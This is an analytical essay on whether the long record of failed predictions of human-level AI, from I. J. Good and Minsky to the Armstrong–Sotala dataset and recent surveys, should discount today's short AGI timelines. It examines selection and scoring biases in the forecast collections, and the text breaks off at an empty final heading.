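# Whether the record of failed AI predictions should discount today's short timelines

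## The argument from past failures and the forecasts it is aimed at

Artificial intelligence became a field of research in 1956, at a summer conference at Dartmouth College, and some of its founders soon predicted dates by which machines would match the human mind. Those dates passed without such machines, and so has every later date that has come due. In 2026 a number of well-informed forecasters again expect them within a few years, and a common reply is that people in the field have made such predictions for seventy years. The reply amounts to an argument that when a kind of forecast keeps failing, the next forecast of that kind deserves less belief. How much less depends on what the earlier forecasters claimed and how closely today's forecasts resemble theirs.

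### The event and its definitions

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The term is loose, which makes it useful for comparing forecasters whose targets differ slightly. Most current forecasters prefer the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which they mean roughly the same thing. Their exact definitions vary, so a date for AGI is of little use without its definition.

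Surveys of AI researchers use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered, defines HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that could do all of a law firm's business but could not rewire its offices would count as human-level AI but not as HLMI.

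The same survey shows how much forecasts depend on wording. Some respondents were asked when HLMI would arrive, and others were asked about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so full automation ought to be possible no later than HLMI. Yet the respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this gap of about 69 years as a framing effect, a difference caused by how the question is worded. Respondents were assigned a version at random, so a difference in temperament between the two groups is a poor explanation. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methodology that the forecasts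 are "rough estimates" and gives little reason to rely on the exact numbers.

Short timelines are forecasts that give at least even odds to human-level AI within about ten years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* counts Eli Lifland as having short timelines because his median for AGI is about 2031. It contrasts him with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. A forecaster's median is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened, which can differ from the mode, the single most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario in *AI 2027* around their modal year, and their medians were somewhat later, so if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, they will have missed their most likely year but not yet their medians.

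### Dates that have passed

The clearest early examples come from I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes Good's 1959 guess that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that it would happen within a hundred years, which Good thought "odds on". In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years.

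Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" machines would have taken over nearly every kind of intellectual work. On an ordinary reading of the word, his time ran out in the 1990s. (He denied ever giving the much nearer date that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970.)

Some researchers were less hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% thought computers with adult human intelligence would arrive within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. The first group's forecasts had failed by 1992 and the second group's by 2022, but the third group's could still prove right.

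Only three of the 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined appeared between 1971 and 1992, even though the early 1980s were boom years. The excitement then was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs that captured a specialist's decisions in one narrow area, and he found little sign that people expected human-level AI soon. Another 18 of the forecasts came from a circle of futurists that formed around internet mailing lists in the 1990s. The present boom has begun to produce missed forecasts too. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, lists that forecast as a miss.

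### How far apart forecasters are now

Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and their timelines are among the shortest that come with a published model. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they now expect AI to overtake human AI researchers in 2027. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) give much later dates. LEAP is a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The two groups' forecasts also use very different definitions.

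| Who, and when | The event | The forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
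| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |

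A superhuman AI researcher has to master only one profession, so it need not be human-level AI, and the gap between 2027 and 2050 overstates the disagreement. The disagreement is still large when similar targets are compared. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That is a harder target than LEAP's AGI, which has to beat only the 90th percentile. The median LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, so the overall chance by 2039 is about 20%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

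These sums are approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. LEAP also asked when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which may be later than when it first exists, but a lag of a few years would not close the gap. The superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, gave similar answers. They also say 80%, with a median of 2047.

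The median LEAP expert does not hold short timelines, so an argument against short timelines gives little reason to discount that forecast. The argument applies instead to the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the heads of the leading companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

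Many of these numbers have moved quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the HLMI median moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The AI Futures Project's latest shift took less than three months. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. By November the whole team thought 2027 likely, chiefly because of an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. Defenders of short timelines can fairly say that this forecasting responds to measurements, which Good's guesses did not. It also means that an error in one or two measurements could change the forecast date substantially.

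### The argument in four premises

Doubt of this kind is older than the present boom. In 1982, when expert systems were in fashion, the MIT researcher Patrick Winston told *Fortune* magazine that he feared "romantic expectations that, unfulfilled, will lead to great disappointment, as happened before". Winston was a leading figure in the field and was reasoning from its record. The article, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, also describes a mistake that could produce such a record, the "first-step fallacy", in which people take success with a simple system for the first step towards an intelligent machine and then discover how hard the next step is. Muehlhauser reports encountering the modern version of the argument, that AI "has been prone to repeated over-hype in the past" and today's projections are therefore likely to be too optimistic as well.

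Set out in full, the argument from the record runs:

1. Past dated forecasts of human-level AI were mostly too early.
2. The forecasts that people cite are a fair sample of those that forecasters made.
3. Today's short timelines belong with them in method, evidence and bias.
4. The failure rate of such a class of forecasts is a good guide to its next member.

*Conclusion:* belief in short timelines should fall well below what present evidence alone would suggest.

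The conclusion concerns the size of a discount, which is how much one lowers belief in a forecast because of how earlier forecasts of its kind turned out. Suppose someone looks only at current systems and trends and gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If the record lowers that estimate to 20%, the discount is 30 percentage points. Lowering it to 47% would also be a discount, but a much smaller one than sceptics have in mind. Few people would object to a discount of three points, so the dispute is mostly over the words "well below". Those words also make the argument harder to establish, because a large discount requires all four premises to hold to a fair degree.

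The failures of Good and Minsky are real, and they make premise 1 look like the safest of the four. But until human-level AI arrives, the only settled forecasts are those whose dates have passed, and all of them are misses. In the 1972 survey, every answer settled by 2022 was wrong, but the 42% of respondents who had said "more than 50 years" had not yet been counted. A perfect record of failure among settled forecasts would therefore appear whether the whole field had been wildly optimistic or most of it had been sober and a minority had guessed low.

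In his own reply, Muehlhauser questions premise 2. About 70% of the forecasts in the collection come from three sources, which are the earliest AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s, and a set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled it worked for an institute with close ties to those same futurists, and they may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. He writes that the 65 forecasts "may also represent a heavily biased sample", and he declines to draw strong conclusions from any pattern in them. He also suspects that early researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to publish a date than those who expected it. This is a reason to think we don't know how good the full record was, which is a weaker claim than that it was good. Newer tallies have a similar problem. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions by September 2026 and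 found one correct, but it is meant to log "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, attacks premise 3. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts and concludes that nearly everyone he scored "expected AI to progress more slowly than it did". If recent forecasters tend to underestimate progress, it is hard to argue that they share Good and Minsky's bias towards early dates. But Todd's evidence is about test scores, revenue and particular feats such as solving famous mathematical problems. Forecasters could underestimate progress on all of these and still predict human-level AI too early, if it is further away than the tests suggest. His evidence does weaken the assumption that enthusiasts always overestimate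 AI progress.

Premise 4 is the most abstract, and it is odd because the forecasts it counts all concern one event, the arrival of human-level AI. When a weather forecaster predicts rain on a hundred days and is right on thirty, those are a hundred separate trials, and 30% is a sensible starting point for judging the next prediction. But if human-level AI has not arrived by 2026, the forecasts for 1978, 1994 and 2025 have all failed for that single reason, and another fifty missed dates would add much less than fifty times the evidence. A sceptic can grant this and keep a more modest version of the premise. The early failures show that able people close to the work more than once mistook real progress for nearness to the goal. This evidence about expert judgement does not depend on counting the misses as independent.

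## What the collected predictions show

Testing premise 1, that past dated forecasts of human-level AI were mostly too early, requires a collection of forecasts. The best-known one began at the Singularity Institute, a Californian research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI since 1950. They found 257, some of which were philosophical arguments that computers can never think. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date or something close to one. These are a small part of what people have predicted. AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including surveys, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers.

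### Turning a remark into a date

Very few of the 95 predictions gave a year with a probability attached, so Stuart Armstrong read extracts from the sources and reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median respondent's answer to a survey. If someone gave a year by which AI was 50% likely, he used that year. Some people gave dates only for a partial AI or a superintelligent one, and he left those dates unadjusted because the list held about as many of one as of the other. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement because they can describe either a range or a deadline. He included predictions of anything close to AGI, however it was defined. In a talk, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), he explained that he had so little data that splitting it into categories would have let him say even less. One of the 95 is his own 2007 guess that AI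 would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction and wrote in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stood by it.

AI Impacts later cut the collection to the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser examined. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the editors removed survey summaries, duplicates, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. They also dropped some data that looked biased and added a few forecasts that the search had missed. They interpreted the statements differently too, because the midpoint rule can mislead. Someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as someone who says "within about 100 years", but the rule puts them 50 years apart. AI Impacts instead recorded the year from which a person implied that AI was more likely than not, and the year up to which they implied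 it was less likely than not. The medians are 2037 and 2033 respectively. Armstrong's median is 2030 in both versions of the data.

### The spread and the cluster

The forecasts vary widely. Experts' dates commonly differ by fifty years, and seven of the 95 dates fall after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala also describe a cluster of forecasts 15 to 25 years ahead. By their count, 34 of the 95 dates (36%) were 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made.

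Nearly two-thirds of the forecasts fall outside the cluster, and AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* calls the evidence for a habit of saying "about 20 years" weak and finds little sign of a bias behind it. The unkind explanation for such a habit is that a date about 20 years away is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass anyone mid-career. The evidence is weaker still for another popular theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

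Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that expert forecasts could not be distinguished from non-expert ones. About a third of the expert forecasts fell in the cluster (21 of 62), as did a slightly larger share of the non-expert forecasts (13 of 33). The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 looked much the same. They concluded that expertise added no visible benefit and that recent forecasts could well suffer from the same biases as the failed ones. This would give premises 1 and 3 a good deal of support, but both comparisons turned out to be flawed.

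### The misread column

Katja Grace explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published spreadsheet did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Eight of its columns recorded how each person had reached their prediction, for instance by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One column, labeled "expert authority", seems to have marked both experts who gave a date on intuition alone and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. That label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the 2012 paper, which left 33 for the "non-experts". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

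An expert who gave reasons could therefore be classed as a non-expert. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appear in both groups, because each gave a bare opinion once and something more another time. Grace found only about ten entries obviously dubious, though another 30 were doubtful for other reasons. She concluded that the comparison is weak evidence about experts either way.

Armstrong sorted the forecasters by field for the correction. AGI researchers here are people who work specifically on general intelligence rather than another part of AI.

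| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers chose the 10-to-25-year window twice as often as other AI researchers (54% against 27%), and half of the "others" put AI more than 75 years away. But the percentages fit groups of only about 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, so the 54% is probably seven people and the 27% six. If the two groups of researchers had the same habits, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in that direction, about one time in nine. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports the same ordering in the median dates of forecasts made since 2000, with 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for AI researchers and 2101 for others. Those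 figures come from an edited version of the same data, so they are not an independent sample.

The correction removes a reason to think that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that experts forecast better. Their predictions could differ from outsiders' because they know more or because they are more enthusiastic about their own field, as some suspect of AGI researchers. Armstrong also pointed out that every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

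People still cite the original claim despite the correction. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, two years before Grace's post, when nobody had spotted the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2026, quotes the sentence about experts being "indistinguishable" from non-experts and does not mention the error.

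### Comparing failed forecasts with all forecasts

The other comparison, between failed forecasts and the whole set, has a subtler fault, which is that short forecasts come due sooner and so are overrepresented among the failures. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains this with an invented case. In a smaller version of it, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty, and this happens in 1980, 1990 and 2000. By 2011, all three of the ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts are therefore shorter on average than the full set, even though forecasters' habits never changed.

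If forecasting habits had stayed constant, the actual forecasts that failed should have had shorter timelines than the rest. Their timelines were about the same, which suggests that habits had changed. The similarity is therefore not evidence that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes.

Comparing old forecasts with new ones gives the sceptic more support. AI Impacts found that forecasts from before and after 2000 looked ahead by similar lengths of time. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could easily be chance. If forecasters had been learning from events, we might expect the typical predicted wait to have shrunk over time. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because a reasonable person's predicted wait can also stay the same. Someone who gives AI a constant 3.4% chance of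 arriving each year will always put even odds on it arriving in the next 20 years, however long they have already waited.

All six forecasts from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

### How many have come due

By 2012, 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed. The median date is 2030, so at most 47 can have passed by the end of 2026. In the edited collection, at most 32 of the 65 can have passed by then. Fewer than half of the forecasts in either collection have therefore failed so far.

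The count also depends on how the forecasts are scored. The table below scores six forecasts, whether or not they are in Armstrong's data, first by his rules and then as each author stated them. The wording of the first three comes from Muehlhauser, and the wording of the other three comes from AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*.

| Forecast | As a single date | As its author gave it |
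|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1959: 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1980: missed | 1972–1989: missed |
| I. J. Good, 1965: "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | 1982 or 2000, depending on the reading: missed | A probability somewhat above 50% |
| John McCarthy, who helped to found the field, 1977: five to 500 years | 2229: open | 1982–2477: open |
| Ray Solomonoff, 1985: one to 50 years for a general theory, then 10 or 15 for a machine near human level in some technical professions | 2023: missed | 1996–2050: open |
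| David Waltz, 1988: human-level hardware in 2017, then perhaps another 20 years | 2037: open | About 2037: open |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993: less than 30 years | 2008 or 2023, depending on the reading: missed | By 2023: missed |

Scoring by ranges changes Solomonoff's forecast from a miss to undecided. This method can lower the number of misses but never raise it, because a range ends later than its midpoint. It also rewards vague forecasts. McCarthy's can't be counted as a miss until 2477, but its range was too wide for anyone to plan around.

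Scoring by probability replaces the count. If Good's "more probable than not" meant 55%, he left a 45% chance for what happened. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect. Good would score 0.30, someone who had said 50% would score 0.25, and someone who had said 95% would score 0.90, whereas the single-date method counts all three as the same failure.

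Surveys have this problem too. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists a median forecast of 2022 for the 1972 survey of computer scientists. Under Armstrong's rule, the whole survey counts as one forecast for that year, and so as one miss. Counted individually, about three in five respondents have missed and the rest have not.

### Why the failure rate is 100%

Until human-level AI exists, the failure rate among forecasts that have come due has to be 100%, even for forecasters of great skill.

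Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2045, and that some decades ago 91 people each predicted a different year from 2000 to 2090. Their median forecast is exactly right. At the end of 2026, the 27 forecasts for 2000 through 2026 have all failed. Those forecasts average 2013, so anyone who judged the group by them alone would conclude that its predictions are, on average, 32 years too early.

Until AI exists, the only forecasts that can be proved right are those that say it will *not* exist by some date. The 1972 respondents who expected a longer wait were right in this way. The record contains few such forecasts. In his first report on the data, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong noted that people in the early days of computing were quite willing to call AI impossible, but that this gave him no date to plot.

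A forecast can fail in several ways, some easier to detect in the data than others. The simplest is a wrong date. Every forecast that has come due gave the wrong date, and many of the open ones must too, because forecasts fifty years apart cannot all be close to the truth. AI Impacts infers from this disagreement that individual forecasts are often off by decades, but says that the forecasts taken together may still be informative.

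Forecasters can also err consistently in one direction, too early or too late, which is the error alleged in premise 1. We cannot yet tell whether the collection as a whole has such a bias, because a forecast that is too early can be identified once its date passes, but one that is too late cannot be identified until the predicted machine arrives.

Overconfidence means giving a range that is too narrow or a probability that is too extreme, and someone can be overconfident without leaning early or late. Measuring it requires stated ranges or probabilities, but few of the 95 predictions include any, and Armstrong's method discards those that exist. He still suspected overconfidence, mainly because AI forecasters get almost no feedback on their guesses. In the 2012 talk he advised widening the uncertainty in both directions, and his own 80% range was 5 to 100 years. This argument supports wider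 ranges rather than later dates, although people often cite his work as evidence for later dates.

### What the misses can still reveal

Even a record made up entirely of failures contains information about the size of the errors. In 1962, Good guessed that human-level AI would arrive in 1978, 16 years later. It has now been 64 years, so his estimate of the wait was too short by a factor of at least four. Vinge allowed 30 years in 1993, and 33 have passed. If human-level AI came in 2028, his estimate would have been about 14% too short, which is a respectable result for a 30-year forecast. Both errors will keep growing until human-level AI arrives. So far, the record contains some very large errors from the 1960s and some later ones that may turn out to be small.

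The direction of error is also clear for any group whose dates have all passed. The six published forecasts from before 1980 looked less than 30 years ahead, so the last of them had come due by 2010, and all six were too early. Six is a very small sample, however. The 1972 survey covered more than sixty people, and its median of 50 years was the third longest of the eleven surveys that AI Impacts compared. That median is rough because the answer options jumped from 20 years to 50. A majority of the respondents were also too early, but as a group they were much more cautious than Good or Minsky.

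Premise 1 therefore holds for the early forecasts. Whether it holds for the whole collection depends on when human-level AI arrives, which is the question in dispute. Most of the 95 forecasts would have been too early if it arrived in 2060, but at least 48 would have been too late if it arrived in 2029, and the premise would then be false. A sceptic who cites all 95 as premature to argue against a date such as 2029 has already assumed that 2029 is wrong.

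## Which predictions get remembered

Premise 2 is that the forecasts people cite are a fair sample of the forecasts people made. But a forecast gets cited only if its author states it publicly, an editor prints it, a collector finds it and later writers think it worth repeating. If forecasts that AI will arrive soon are more likely to pass these steps, the surviving record will look more optimistic than the field was.

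### Who speaks up

People who volunteer a date tend to give an earlier one than people who answer a survey. AI Impacts compared the two for similar groups and found that survey medians were up to two decades later, and roughly one decade later overall. One survey, mostly of people outside AI, had a median of 2085, against 2062 for comparable public statements. But AGI researchers interviewed in 2011 and 2012 gave a median of 2031, two years earlier than the figure for AGI researchers' public statements. The comparison was rough and ignored most other differences between the groups. AI Impacts concluded that people's eagerness to share surprising views probably makes the median public statement too early by less than a decade.

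Those surveys all date from 2005 or later. There is little evidence of what researchers expected in the early decades, since Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view on how fast the field would move. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said more than most. He wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines growing smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. He expected remarkable advances from one approach to AI within ten or twenty years, but he gave no year for human-level machines that could be included in a list of predicted dates.

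The pressure on speakers probably favoured early dates on balance, but researchers sometimes had reasons to sound cautious. In June 1972, ten prominent men from machine intelligence research and related industries met at Lake Como to discuss the threats that human-level machines might pose. They said it was too early to speculate about the effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, calls the statement disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding.

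### The quotation Minsky denied

The most embarrassing forecast of the period is one that Marvin Minsky may never have made. A *Life* magazine article about a robot called Shakey (Darrach, 1970) quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978, there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being.

According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up" and said he had actually agreed with John McCarthy at the time that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years of hard work. Other errors in the article give some reason to believe him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions,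 though it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described things he had never seen.

There is also some reason to doubt Minsky. He was recalling his opinions nearly thirty years later, and Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing McCarthy's range before 1981. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that before he interviewed Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him of Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised against using any remark that Minsky would not repeat three times. So Minsky may have said the line without meaning it, and whether or not he said it, it is poor evidence of what he believed.

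Minsky was still wrong without the disputed quotation, because he predicted "within a generation" in his own 1967 book. The quotation makes his error look worse than it was by putting his deadline at 1978 instead of the 1990s.

The article also illustrates how publication can favour early dates. Darrach reported that other AI researchers thought Minsky's timetable wishful and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. He also mentioned sceptics, many of them hardware engineers who thought talk of computer autonomy was "cybernetic hoopla", but he gave no dates for them. The only two predictions readers got were therefore early ones. One magazine article can't show how editors behaved in general, and a reporter this careless may have got the fifteen years wrong too.

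### What Simon wrote next

Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in a 1960 essay on the future of the corporation that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". This is one of the most quoted early forecasts, but people rarely quote the next sentence, in which he wrote that humans would keep their greatest comparative advantage in flexible work in rough surroundings. His examples included driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

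Comparative advantage is the principle that work goes to whoever is *relatively* better at it. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. Simon therefore expected people to have plenty of jobs in 1980, and Muehlhauser doubts he meant HLMI or anything like it.

Simon was not predicting HLMI as the surveys define it, which requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than people. But a person can keep a comparative advantage over a machine that can do the entire job, so Simon did not retract his first sentence with his second. He still predicted what machines would be able to do by 1980, and he was wrong. He really was optimistic in those years, and said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years.

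The essay's most famous sentence is a prediction that failed, although Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, calls the essay "marvelous but somewhat neglected" and thinks its predictions about how people and machines would divide up work have held up remarkably well. Boys Who Cried AI, a website of failed predictions, prints only the famous sentence and takes it from a 1965 book, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. The site also attributes the *Life* quotation to Minsky without mentioning his denial. Other compilers take more care. For example, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes Minsky but notes that he disputed the quotation.

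More cautious statements from the same years are much less famous. Also in 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider suggested that people and computers might work in partnership for about 15 years before machines could do much military thinking alone, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

### What the collectors found

Muehlhauser found these quotations during a short study of whether today's forecasts need correcting for past over-optimism. He read or skimmed several histories of AI, tracked down the original texts of many predictions, and considered how he might have reacted to the hype and the criticism at the time. He often found that secondary sources disagreed with the originals. This matters for the collection of 65 forecasts because its compilers assembled much of it without the originals.

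He also sorted the 65 forecasts by where they came from. The group sizes he printed add up to 75, so one of them must be wrong.

| Source of the forecasts | Number | Share of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 | 8% |
| Futurists from the mailing lists of the 1990s | 18 | 28% |
| Alexander Kruel's interviews, 2011–2012 | 23 | 35% |
| Everyone else | 29 as printed, probably 19 | 29% |

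The mistake is almost certainly in the last row. Muehlhauser says the other three groups make up about 70% of the collection. They contain 46 forecasts, which is 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75, so the "29" should probably be 19.

Kruel, a transhumanist, put roughly the same questions to everyone he interviewed, among them the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. More than a third of the collection therefore resembles a survey, and eagerness to speak should have affected it less. But the way the collectors found the interviews is a problem, because most appeared on LessWrong, a website created by MIRI, the institute that paid for the search. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the group of 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from the machine learning community might have found a fairly different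 set of forecasts, and he found several himself that the collection lacked. He had helped to bring about the sample he was criticising, since Armstrong thanks him and the institute for commissioning and paying for it.

A search centred on futurists probably favours early dates. Among forecasts made since 2000, AI Impacts gives a median of 2030 for futurists and 2051 for AI researchers who do not specialise in general intelligence. But this bias has added few failed predictions so far, because the eight futurists who made forecasts before 2000 had a median of 2031, and most of their dates are still to come. The seven AI researchers from the same period had a median of 1988. The collectors' contacts may have made the field look more optimistic than it was, but they don't explain the early misses, which came mostly from AI scientists.

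### Sixty-seven scientists, two entries

Michie's "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (*Nature*, 1973) reports a survey of 67 computer scientists from 1972, two years after Darrach's article. Only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, so even if fifteen years was a common guess among the people Darrach met, it was not common in this group.

Michie thought that primitive working models of a complete thinking system were "not very far off", but he treated the wait for near-human performance as a separate matter and warned that nobody had an objective basis for predicting it. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear who ran the poll. It also says that almost all the respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, which fits the 27% only if most of that group chose the twenty-year option rather than a shorter one.

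The whole poll should have counted as one forecast, for 2022, under Armstrong's rule, but it seems to have been entered twice in Armstrong and Sotala's data. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found an apparent second entry under the names of Oscar Firschein and Stephen Coles, who had also reported the poll. The 67 scientists polled thus account for two of the 95 entries, one of them by accident, and a single remark by Good accounts for another.

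Early AI researchers look less optimistic when we count people instead of entries. Grace counts 63 respondents, perhaps because a few skipped the question, and eleven other predictions from before 1980. Even if all eleven had given human-level AI less than 20 years, only about 28 of the 74 forecasts, or 38%, would have been that optimistic. She concludes that AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days but soon came to hold views similar to those of their successors.

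Later writers had little chance to notice. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reprinted the figures in a clearer table and began by calling machines "still remote" from human levels of intelligence. In 2016 the ACM Digital Library, a large index of computing research, listed one citation of the paper. The index no doubt missed some, but Simon's sentence has been quoted more often.

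### Sceptics who were wrong

The record could also be unfair to optimists if people forget the sceptics' mistakes. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in a 1961 book that translation between languages requires intuition, which computers cannot have. According to Muehlhauser, who stopped reading after four chapters, Taube also seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, although he admitted that some programs already learned to play games such as checkers. Computers now translate routinely. But Taube gave no deadline, so his claim doesn't fit in most lists of failed predictions.

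The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era, meaning the boom in AI based on large neural networks. The language model GPT-3 appeared that year and the boom accelerated. Keenable includes this among 29 predictions whose deadlines had passed by August 2026. Of the twelve made since 2016, it is the only one that was too pessimistic.

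The list includes only predictions with a missed deadline. Optimists usually say that something will happen by a certain year, while sceptics more often say that it will not happen for a long time, or ever, which leaves no deadline to miss. The sceptics' share of one in twelve is therefore very weak evidence about which side is wrong more often.

Sceptics have misjudged what particular kinds of machine could do, so anyone who trusts optimists less because of their record should look at the sceptics' record too. Finding more mistakes like Taube's would not undo the failed predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, however, and no sceptic can yet have been wrong about human-level AI itself.

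Collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome removes the temptation to pick famous failures, but the forecasts can still be misread. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions*, one such list, asked why a forecast of a century's progress in a decade was dated 2035. The decade was to begin whenever AI became powerful enough, not in 2025. Some forecasters now publish their own histories. Eli Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* lists the median dates for AGI that he and Daniel Kokotajlo have given, going back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's was 2070. Lifland could find no numbers from Kokotajlo's first five years of following the field.

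### How a small bias grows

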